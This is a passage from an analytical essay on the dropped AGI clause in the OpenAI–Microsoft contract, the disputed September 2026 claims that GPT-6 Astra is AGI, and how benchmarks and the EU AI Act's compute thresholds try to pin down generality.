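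OpenAI could also benefit from the clause without using it. Fortune describes the power to declare AGI as possible leverage for changing Microsoft's rights. Vagueness probably strengthened that leverage, because OpenAI could credibly threaten to declare AGI at almost any time, instead of only when a system was close to passing a precise test. Still, Microsoft would surely have contested a doubtful declaration, and after October 2025 a refusal by the panel would have embarrassed OpenAI as it prepared to sell shares to the public.

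### Dates in place of a milestone

On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can offer all its products on any cloud. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft the same percentage of revenue until 2030, up to a total limit and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue. The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and GeekWire later reported that the companies had removed it.

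The Information put the limit on payments at $38 billion. At 20 per cent, OpenAI would reach it after

38 / 0.20 = 190

billion dollars of revenue. Suppose the payments were a steady $10 billion a year. Under the October terms, Microsoft would have earned $20 billion if the panel had verified AGI after two years, and $100 billion if it had done so after ten. Under the amendment it gets $38 billion, in a little under four years, whatever happens to AI. Both companies gave up the chance of a very good result to avoid a very bad one, and neither has to guess how a panel would vote.

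### Why the clause ended

One explanation is that a contract cannot rest on an undefined milestone. Reuters compares the clause with catastrophe bonds, whose buyers receive regular payments for taking on the risk of disasters such as hurricanes. After a hurricane in 2008, a reinsurer and its bondholders spent five years disputing what their bond covered. Such bonds have since moved towards triggers that anyone can check, such as the wind speed at a particular place. Companies that buy experimental drugs similarly tie later payments to whether regulators approve the drug by a certain date. OpenAI and Microsoft also ended up with a term that anyone can check, because it is tied to the year 2030.

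The clause lasted almost seven years and helped make possible a deal that Microsoft badly needed. OpenAI never declared AGI, so no court ever found the clause unenforceable. The companies involved had not entirely given up on such terms. Reuters cites a report that Amazon's investment could depend on whether OpenAI goes public or achieves AGI. Altman said that OpenAI was making no new deals that stop at AGI, but the reason given was that AGI was a "near-term thing". A milestone expected soon is a bad end date for a long partnership, even if everyone agrees on what it means.

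The other explanation, which fits the timing well, is that the companies traded the clause away for ordinary commercial reasons. In February, Amazon had become the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, says that Microsoft signalled that it might dispute that deal. Siegler, in *Microsoft Claws Away 'The Clause' as OpenAI Claws Back Some Independence*, notes that the amendment came a day before an Amazon cloud event and suggests that OpenAI got to sell through Amazon in exchange for Microsoft getting rid of the clause. A fixed limit on payments would also be easier to explain to people buying OpenAI's shares.

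Microsoft needed exclusivity less by then. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM.’* points to three AI models that Microsoft had built itself, and the company was also working with Anthropic. It also had reason to want OpenAI to sell more widely. Foley reports that OpenAI accounted for 45 per cent of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or about $280 billion, which OpenAI could pay for only if its business kept growing.

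The commercial explanation for what happened in April 2026 is the stronger one, but it can't be complete. Microsoft was trying to remove the clause by June 2025, well before the Amazon deal. According to Jin, though, it would have accepted the clause in return for exclusive access to OpenAI's technology after AGI. By then its main objection was apparently to what it would lose, and a clearer definition would not have changed that. The vague definition made the loss harder to predict and probably made Microsoft more eager to bargain.

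A contract with a precise test, such as a fixed list of jobs and a pass mark for each, might therefore have ended much the same way. Microsoft would still have wanted to keep its rights, and OpenAI would still have wanted to sell through Amazon. But the bargaining would have been different, because both companies could have watched the scores approach the pass marks and estimated what the clause was worth.

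The dates removed the need to decide when AGI had arrived, but they also defeated the clause's original purpose. In 2019 OpenAI had excluded AGI from the licence so that no investor would control it. Microsoft is now entitled to OpenAI's models until 2032 however capable they become, and Brockman's remarks about AGI in September 2026 did not affect that entitlement.

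## The September 2026 statements that AGI had arrived

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, four months after it and Microsoft removed the AGI clause from their contract. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Neither statement ended a licence or created a legal duty, and Roytburg (2026) reported in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that the stock market did not react.

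### What Brockman, Huang and Altman said

Brockman left room for doubt. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes a prediction that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and that "it might be about this model". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but let users decide whether Astra qualified. Siegler quotes an account in which a journalist asked whether this was a formal declaration, and Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

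In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold". Whether that is true depends on what people count as AGI as well as on what the models can do. If everyone has their own threshold, AGI arrives when a model passes the median person's, and Brockman cited no evidence of where that is.

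Huang's post had no such hedges. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) explains that he was replying to the head of Crusoe, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Crusoe built OpenAI's data centre there. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and Huang's post mentioned the Nvidia chips that trained Astra and the 400,000 due to come online next. Nvidia's financial interest is a good reason to want a definition of AGI that outsiders can check, though it doesn't make Huang's claim false.

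Huang had offered a definition of AGI before. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) reports that in 2024 Huang said AGI might arrive within five years if it meant passing almost any exam designed for people. In March 2026 Huang said on a podcast that AGI had already been achieved. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that this claim rested on the success of OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, and on the idea that an AI could run a billion-dollar company, though not Nvidia. Passing exams and running a company are very different standards, and the September post mentioned neither.

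Sam Altman had recently called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term", Information Age reports. But Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) says that about a week before the launch, he told *TIME* that OpenAI was not quite at AGI but would have an internal system worth the name by the end of the year. Around the same time Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company had come 80 per cent of the way to AGI. In August Joshua Achiam, its chief futurist, had discussed whether society had already crossed the threshold without fully recognising it (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026, *OpenAI’s Joshua Achiam*).

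These people worked at the same company and presumably knew about the same models, so it is much more likely that they meant different things by AGI than that they disagreed about what the models could do. Altman had said in late 2025 that "we built AGI". OpenAI's models improved over the following months, so when he changed to "not quite", he must have been using a higher standard or speaking more loosely.

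### Definitions that journalists supplied

The AGI Society, a group of AGI researchers, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) on 10 September. The comparison points out that neither Brockman nor Huang specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Journalists had to explain AGI to readers and chose different definitions.

| Article | Definition it gave for AGI |
|---|---|
| Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work |
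| Fortune (2026) | Doing all economically valuable work as well as people or better |
| The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) | Being generally smarter than humans |

Only the first definition is the wording in OpenAI's Charter. Changing "most" to "all" makes the standard far higher, because a system that beat people at 60 per cent of valuable work would meet the first definition but not the second. The Next Web also reports that Brockman used the third definition, which it wrongly attributes to the Charter. The remarks that other outlets quote contain no definition, so the AGI Society's account seems more reliable on this point.

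Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that "generally smarter" raises the questions of which humans, at what, and with what tools. Johnson also objected to the Charter's definition because what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward.

Even if Brockman meant the Charter's definition, Astra's published results wouldn't settle whether it meets that definition. Astra completed 41.4 per cent of AutomationBench, a test of office workflows, and 59.3 per cent of Agents' Last Exam, a set of complex professional tasks. Failing more than half of the office workflows doesn't rule out outperforming people, because the pass rates don't show whether a typical office worker would complete 30 per cent of the same workflows or 95.

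The Charter doesn't mention reliability either. Huxiu reports that Astra could work alone for 12 hours if a 50 per cent success rate was good enough, but for only 70 minutes if it had to succeed 80 per cent of the time. An employer who can easily check the work might accept a 50 per cent success rate, while a hospital would probably want much more than 80 per cent.

### The tests researchers had proposed

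Brockman and Huang had not named a test, so the AGI Society compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed. It first conceded that no generally accepted test exists.

| Test | What it involves | Astra's result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Using a computer | 72.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Unfamiliar games | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional tasks | 59.3% |
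| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Working through a command line | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions, with tools | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Office workflows | 41.4% |
| Turing's imitation game | Passing as human in conversation | Only evidence from earlier GPT models |
| Lovelace Test | Creating something its designers can't account for | Only evidence from earlier GPT models |

The comparison also covers older proposals that are much harder to run. The coffee test needs a robot, and so does the Robot Student Test, in which a machine enrols at a university and earns a degree. Nils Nilsson's employment test would require a machine to do the jobs that people are paid to do. According to the AGI Society, testers had evaluated Astra on reasoning, computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. The list does not include physical ability,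 and the society says some other proposed parts of general intelligence had not been directly tested.

Most of the tests with a direct result are recent ones that a computer can score quickly. This is understandable for a model released a week earlier, but it means the evidence was strongest where testing is easiest. Nilsson's test is the closest to the Charter's definition, but it would take months of comparison with people in many occupations.

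On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The society points out that a more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra then helped put it into a form that a computer could check. Crediting Astra with the discovery would combine the abilities of two systems, which the "unified" condition in Metaculus's easier question is meant to prevent.

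Other test results gave little reason to single out Astra. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 61 on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The model it replaced had the same score, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored five points higher. Anyone who called Astra AGI because of its general ability had at least as much reason to call Fable 5.1 AGI.

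### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Brockman drew particular attention to ARC-AGI-3, the third version of Chollet's test. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to discover the goal and the rules by trying things. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize, which runs the test, evaluated Astra in two harnesses, and its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score for each, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

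In the standard harness, the model gets everything it needs to solve the game, but only the notes it writes to itself carry over from one request to the next. A person working this way would be like a chess player who forgets their reasoning after each move and has to rely on a notepad. OpenAI's adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work.

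ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning Astra could do before it acted.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, extra reasoning made almost no difference, and Astra did better without it than at maximum effort in the standard harness. This is probably because the model spends much of its effort in the standard harness working out again what it had already understood. Consistent with this, on the games that both setups solved, runs with the adapter used 49 per cent fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) and were about 3.7 times faster.

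News reports often compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The Next Web, which had made this comparison itself, later pointed out that the older model's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that harness, so the fair comparison is still a very large improvement, but about eightfold rather than thirteenfold.

### A model, or a model with its harness

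In the interview with Stratechery, Brockman said that how a system remembers things is a detail, and that what matters is whether the whole system can learn from its user and adapt. 吴 similarly says that the adapter is hard to dismiss as cheating, because AI products always run inside other software. The adapter contains no hints about the games, and any developer can use the features it relies on. There seems to be little reason to remove part of a product's memory before testing it.

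ARC Prize uses the two harnesses for different purposes. The standard one compares models from different companies under the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in it. Brockman's own comments strengthen this argument, because he also praised how far a model can get simply by writing things down in a "scratchpad". The standard harness provides almost exactly that, and Astra fell well short with it.

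A harness can also contribute so much that the score no longer mainly measures the model. ARC Prize tested Astra in a third setup, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run its own programs. Astra built a maze solver for one game, then added tools to predict the movements of guards. The people in ARC Prize's study had no such tools, so ARC Prize advises treating those results as the performance of the model and its tools together. The Next Web reports that another model, Claude Opus 5, went from scoring 30.2 per cent to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia. Anyone who calls Astra AGI because of a near-perfect score in a helpful harness would also have to take seriously the claim that Claude Opus 5 with Nvidia's harness is AGI.

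The right harness depends on the claim. An assembled system could meet the Charter's definition, as long as the same system takes all the tests. Testing whether the model itself learns as well as a person requires the standard harness or something close to it. Hendrycks and colleagues ban many outside tools from their ten-ability test for a similar reason. "Astra is AGI" could mean either claim, and the scores from the two harnesses differ by 37 points on this test.

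Neither score shows that Astra can remember for weeks what it has learned. Astra invented a compact notation to keep track of the games, but Huxiu says it discarded the notation afterwards and could not build on it in later tasks. A system could therefore score 99.9 per cent and still lack long-term memory, as GPT-5 did.

### What ARC Prize concluded

OpenAI's launch post quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calling Astra the best model the organisation had ever tested. ARC Prize was impressed by how few actions Astra needed as well as by its score. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, it had expected machines to need more actions than people even when they won. It set a human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions among those who completed each level, so the baseline reflects the more successful players. With the adapter, Astra beat this baseline on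 96 per cent of levels and used about half as many actions on average.

ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and its games are a small sample of those skills. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize had said at the outset that a top score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the test measures one part of intelligence and that there may never be a single test for all of it.

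Even "as efficiently" has more than one meaning. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished, so the same money would have paid for more than a thousand finished games, far more than the test contains. Astra needed less experience than people but cost much more. ARC Prize chose to measure experience, the focus of Chollet's definition of intelligence, but an employer would care at least as much about cost.

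OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It scored 100 per cent in a harness adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent in the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The gap between the two harnesses had narrowed from 37 points to about 30. By the end of the month, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored higher than Astra in the same standard harness, at 79 per cent, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

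### People who think AGI came earlier

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University announced that AGI had arrived in a 2023 essay, almost three years before Astra. Musser explains their reasoning in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. They noticed that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas separates how general a system is from how good it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but not very good. On this view, AGI arrived with language, because a model that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks.

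Some people with brain damage lose the ability to speak or understand words but can still do mathematics and play chess, so human reasoning can survive the loss of language. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no clean division between language and reasoning. This fits the difficulty Desai and colleagues had in separating knowledge from reasoning in test scores.

This use of the term is coherent and close to what the DeepMind researchers called "Emerging AGI", but attempting any task is a low standard. In 2023, GPT-4 would try to answer almost any question, but Hendrycks and colleagues gave it no points for on-the-spot reasoning.

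A comment in *Nature* in February 2026 also argued that AGI had already arrived. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that such claims confuse high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with real-world flexibility. They think flexibility has always been central to the meaning of AGI.

### People who think it has not come

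Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of generative AI, answered Huang within hours. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Marcus complained of "no evidence and no definitions" and called the post a corporate takeover of a scientific question. Marcus had a definite alternative in the ten tasks from his bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage sort the tasks into three levels.

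| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film; understand a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn written proofs into a form that a computer can check |

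If AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. If not, Brundage gives $20,000. At those odds Brundage's side is worth taking only for someone who thinks AI has more than a 91 per cent chance, because

p × 2,000 = (1 − p) × 20,000

gives p = 10/11. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage only 17 per cent.

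The rules deal sensibly with several problems that arose in other wagers. The two sides agree on a panel of judges, who can decide that a task is feasible even if nobody has done it. Ten separate systems would not count, but the rules allow some tailoring within reasonable limits, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work for each task. That settles part of the harness question in advance. Marcus and Brundage left out robotics so that the bet would not depend on advances in hardware.

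However, the list is too hard to serve as a definition of AGI. The first two levels contain only six tasks, so a system that did everything an ordinary adult and several experts can do would still need two achievements from the top level, and hardly any human could pass. Forrester similarly objects that several of the tasks describe something more like superintelligence. It also notes that Marcus had helped write the ten-ability definition before turning to the ten tasks in this argument.

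Marcus and Brundage only said that success at eight of the ten tasks would be "strong evidence" of generality. That doesn't make failure strong evidence against it, just as losing a marathon doesn't show that a runner is unfit. *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived*, an unsigned summary, reports that Marcus thought Astra met only one or two of the ten. Even if that count is right, it is weaker evidence against Huang's claim than it seems. The tasks Astra most likely met are learning new games, given the ARC-AGI-3 results, and converting proofs, which it did for the Navier–Stokes solution. Converting proofs belongs to the hardest level, so Astra's abilities don't follow the order of difficulty for people.

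Two researchers who helped to popularise the term also told Musser that AGI had not arrived. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn and reason much better than people after reading far less than they do, rather than the whole internet. Ben Goertzel, who had been using Astra, found that it did only what Goertzel could do alone, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first point is a surprising reason to deny that a machine has reached human level, because a system that could do everything an experienced AI researcher does, in less time, would meet most definitions based on work.

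### Facts or words

Bach and Agüera y Arcas would probably describe Astra in much the same way, though only Agüera y Arcas calls it general intelligence. Bach would presumably accept that it can attempt an enormous range of tasks, and Agüera y Arcas that it needed far more text than a person reads in a lifetime.

The method for comparing forecasts can also be used to compare verdicts on whether AGI has arrived. Someone could ask Bach whether Astra meets Agüera y Arcas's standard, and ask Agüera y Arcas whether it meets Bach's. If Bach said yes and Agüera y Arcas said no, they would agree on which standard Astra meets and disagree only about what "AGI" means. Their statements make these answers seem likely, but nobody appears to have asked them.

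Other disagreements are about facts. Quattrociocchi and colleagues doubt that benchmark scores reflect how well a model copes with real situations. Ethan Mollick, who had early access to Astra, reported that it could do complex and meaningful work alone for days, according to Huxiu. More evidence could bring these views closer, such as results from giving Astra ordinary workplace jobs that nobody had prepared for a benchmark. Walsh also makes a factual prediction, that Astra must fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do, but someone who believes AGI has arrived might accept it and say that a few odd gaps don't matter.

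Aguilera Briones gives a reason why even good evidence may not end the argument. The philosopher W. B. Gallie called terms such as democracy and art "essentially contested concepts", which both describe a thing and praise it, so people keep disputing their proper use. "Intelligence" has some of the same features. After the ARC-AGI-3 result, for example, ARC Prize openly admitted that it had wrongly predicted machines would keep needing more moves than people, but it still withheld the AGI label. It had a principled reason, but an outside observer could easily think that no result would ever be enough.

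Huxiu instead argues that the disagreement itself shows AGI has not arrived, because people would have stopped disagreeing if AI had really crossed the threshold. This doesn't follow, because people can keep disagreeing about what the threshold is long after a system has crossed every reasonable version of it. They could also stop disagreeing early if everyone adopted an easy definition.

The September slogan "Astra is AGI" was easier to challenge than "the AGI era". 吴 points out that the first is a technical claim, so anyone who makes it should give readers a definition and independent tests. The second is a judgement about a period of history, which almost no test result could refute. Brockman mostly kept to the second kind of statement, while Huang's claim was much closer to the first.

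### Whether to drop the term

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, argued in 2025 that researchers should give up AGI as a shared goal. One reason is that the shared term gives people the false impression that they are working towards the same thing. Another is that appealing to "generality" lets them postpone deciding what a system is for and how to evaluate it. The paper also objects that the goal of AGI makes choices about values look technical and excludes many of the people affected from those choices. It recommends multiple, more specific goals, set by a wider group of people.

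The September coverage supports the point about consensus, since three articles about one press briefing gave readers three definitions of AGI. But a new name doesn't automatically make the idea clearer. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI", which is just as vague on its own. It is more useful because of the description he gave in 2024, which he could have attached to "AGI" instead. In 吴's summary, Amodei describes a system that matches or exceeds leading experts in most important fields, works alone on tasks lasting up to weeks, and can run as millions of copies.

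Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, defends the vague term by arguing that a vague destination gives a clear direction from far away and becomes unclear only as one approaches it. For example, a city 30 kilometres across takes up about 6 degrees of the horizon for a traveller 300 kilometres from its centre, so "head for the city" is a precise instruction. From 30 kilometres away, it takes up about 53 degrees, and the traveller needs to know which district to aim for.

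This fits the early years of the term, when no program came close to any definition of AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could answer that the definitions implied different research directions even then. An AI needs good robots to replace factory workers, but not to learn efficiently from little experience. Chollet thought simply raising performance was the wrong direction altogether.

Language models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, and Astra improved a great deal on both Chollet's test of learning and very hard mathematics. Progress in physical skill has been less closely linked to progress on these tests. Irving's defence is therefore convincing for much of the past 25 years of research, but by its own logic it gives weaker support to claims in 2026 that AGI has arrived, because by then the differences between definitions were large compared with the progress still needed.

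Huang could have met this higher standard by using the 2024 definition. A post saying "Astra can pass almost any exam designed for people" would have been less exciting, but readers could have checked the claim against published results, and critics such as Marcus could have argued about the missing exams.

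## How the European Union's AI Act defines general-purpose and high-impact models

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places duties on companies that supply "general-purpose" AI models, and heavier duties on those that supply the most advanced models. Announcing that AGI has arrived does not by itself create any duties under the Act. A general-purpose model can fall far short of AGI, but lawmakers still had to decide how general a model must be to qualify. They did this mostly in words, then added a number that a company can calculate from the size of its training run.

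### The chain of definitions

The European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, quotes the definitions and explains how it interprets them in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A general-purpose model displays "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into many other products. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

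Under the Act, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The concern is that such models could do large-scale harm, for example to public health or security.

The terms "significant", "wide", "competently" and "most advanced" all have borderline cases. The Act gives a firm number only at the last step, where it presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic calculations with decimal numbers. The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, but the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the official text of 27 July, shows no change to this rule.

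The Commission's guidelines use two signs to identify a general-purpose model, because the Commission decided it could not list every task such a model should manage. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that an earlier draft set the compute threshold at 10²². The Commission raised it after deciding that some of its example models, which universities and non-profits had trained purely for research, were not typical of what the Act should cover.

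The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that only transcribes speech meets both criteria, since it produces text, but the Commission would not count it as general-purpose. A model below the compute threshold would count if it could do many different things. These exceptions are sensible, but they depend on the same vague phrases that the threshold was supposed to replace. If a transcription model also translates and summarises meetings, nobody can tell from its training compute whether its range of tasks is wide. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

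### Working out the compute

For most language models, a provider can estimate training compute with the formula

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 comes from the way models learn. For each token, the computer does roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to correct it. The small model below is an example from the guidelines, and the other two are imaginary.

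| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10²² |
| Medium | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Large | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |

The small model falls just below the first threshold, the medium one falls between the two, and the large one is well above the second. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes what providers must then do.

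| Training compute | Usual duties |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²³ FLOP | None under the rules for general-purpose models |
| More than 10²³ FLOP | Keep technical documentation; inform companies that build on the model; have a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training data |
| More than 10²⁵ FLOP | All of these, and also notify the Commission; test the model, including with deliberate attacks; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model from theft and misuse |

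Providers of free, open-source models can skip the documentation duties unless their model has systemic risk. Open release would therefore remove a good part of the work for the medium model's provider, but none of it for the large model's.

A provider can also estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 23 days, based on the guidelines' figures for that chip.

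Neither method is exact, so the Commission accepts an estimate if the provider believes it is accurate to within 30 per cent. A company that honestly reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the 10²⁵ threshold, could have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above it.

The lower threshold is also hard to reconcile with the Act's preamble, which suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. The small model has 3.8 billion parameters but falls below the threshold. Another example in the guidelines has only 600 million parameters but exceeds it, because its developers trained it on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. The Commission could use its exceptions to correct either result, but it would have to judge what the models can do.

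### Measuring generality directly

The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and may use benchmarks in future. Its research service, the Joint Research Centre, asked outside experts to look for better measures. One result, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), proposes testing generality itself.

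They began with 14 abilities, partly drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory that Hendrycks and colleagues used for their AGI score. To keep testing manageable, they chose four: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning.

A language model first rates more than 16,000 test questions for how much of each ability they demand. To measure a model's reasoning, testers group the questions by how much reasoning they need and set aside any that demand more of some other ability. This makes a model less likely to lose marks for reasoning because a question was hard to read. The model's score is the level at which it gets half the questions right. Ideally, the levels would also correspond to human performance, so that one person in a thousand could answer a question at level 3. That is hard at the top of the scale, because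 testers might need 100,000 people to find one who could answer a question at level 5.

Burden and colleagues averaged the scores of 15 models in three ways, and the choice of method made little difference. The pass mark mattered much more for these models. The averaging method did have a large effect on GPT-5's AGI score, partly because that score includes long-term memory, which the four abilities here leave out. These counts use the ordinary averages that Burden and colleagues report.

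| Lowest average that counts as general-purpose | Models that pass |
|---|---|
| 3.5 | 8 of 15 |
| 4.0 | 4 of 15 |
| 4.5 | 1 of 15 |

Burden and colleagues leave the choice of threshold to policymakers, but they think 4.0 comes close to what people intuitively consider general-purpose. They give GPT-4o as an example of a model that passes, although it scores 3.90 in their table.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, which ran ChatGPT in 2023, scored 2.30 and fails at every level in the table. But it could translate, summarise, write code and answer questions on almost any subject, which seems to be a wide range of distinct tasks. Its low score shows that it did these tasks less well than later models, but is weak evidence of how many it could do. The Act requires a model to perform its tasks "competently", so some minimum level of skill is reasonable. However, a single average combines breadth with skill, which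 DeepMind's Levels of AGI separated.

### How compute and capability come apart

In the same results, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 4.13, while Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, scored 3.73. If both had trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula would give about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the smaller model and 3.6 × 10²⁵ for Llama. The law would then presume that Llama had high-impact capabilities, but not the higher-scoring smaller model. If a model needed a score of 4.0 to count as general-purpose, Llama would not qualify.

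The smaller model owed much of its ability to distillation from DeepSeek's R1, meaning that its developers trained it on the stronger model's output. Under the guidelines, a provider need not count the compute used to train the stronger model, so a distilled model can gain ability without a matching increase in its counted FLOP. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, the guidelines also cover smaller variants of a general-purpose model. This may be a partial remedy, since it would help when a company distils its own model but probably not when a rival distils it.

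Models can also gain ability from computation at the time of use. The distilled model reasons at length before it answers, which probably explains part of its lead over Llama. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so the medium model would use 1.4 × 10¹³ FLOP for an answer of 100 tokens and 1.4 × 10¹⁵ for one of 10,000. Its training compute is the same in both cases. More reasoning can improve results substantially. GPT-6 Astra's score in the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness, for example, more than tripled between low and maximum reasoning effort.

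Better algorithms have a similar effect. Suppose researchers halve the compute needed to reach a given level of ability each year. A model that takes 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP today would take 2 × 10²⁵ next year and 5 × 10²⁴ in three years. By then a company could build an equally capable model without triggering the presumption.

Compute can also overstate a model's ability. The speech transcriber is an extreme case, but a language model trained on poor data or with an inefficient method would also be less able than its compute suggests. If a developer has a model write 100 practice examples and trains on only the best ten, the guidelines count the compute used to write all 100 unless the data are public. A wasteful developer can therefore end up with a higher figure than a careful one whose model is just as good.

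A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes its provider, with duties of its own, only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the large model, that would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A company could probably teach it a dangerous skill with far less compute. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold and describes the rule as mainly for the future.

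More careful counting would not solve these problems, because compute is only a proxy.

### A standard that moves with the frontier

The Commission treats high-impact capabilities as a level of ability that rises as the most advanced models improve, because the Act compares other models with them. Suppose the best models score 60 on some test in 2026 and 80 in 2027. A new model that scores 62 would have high-impact capabilities in 2026, but an identical one released at the end of 2027 probably would not, even though it would be just as good at breaking into computer networks.

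This is more defensible than it sounds, because if people can already use models that score 80, one more model that scores 62 may add little danger, and defenders have had a year to prepare. But the argument is weaker if all the better models have safeguards and the new one is free to download without any.

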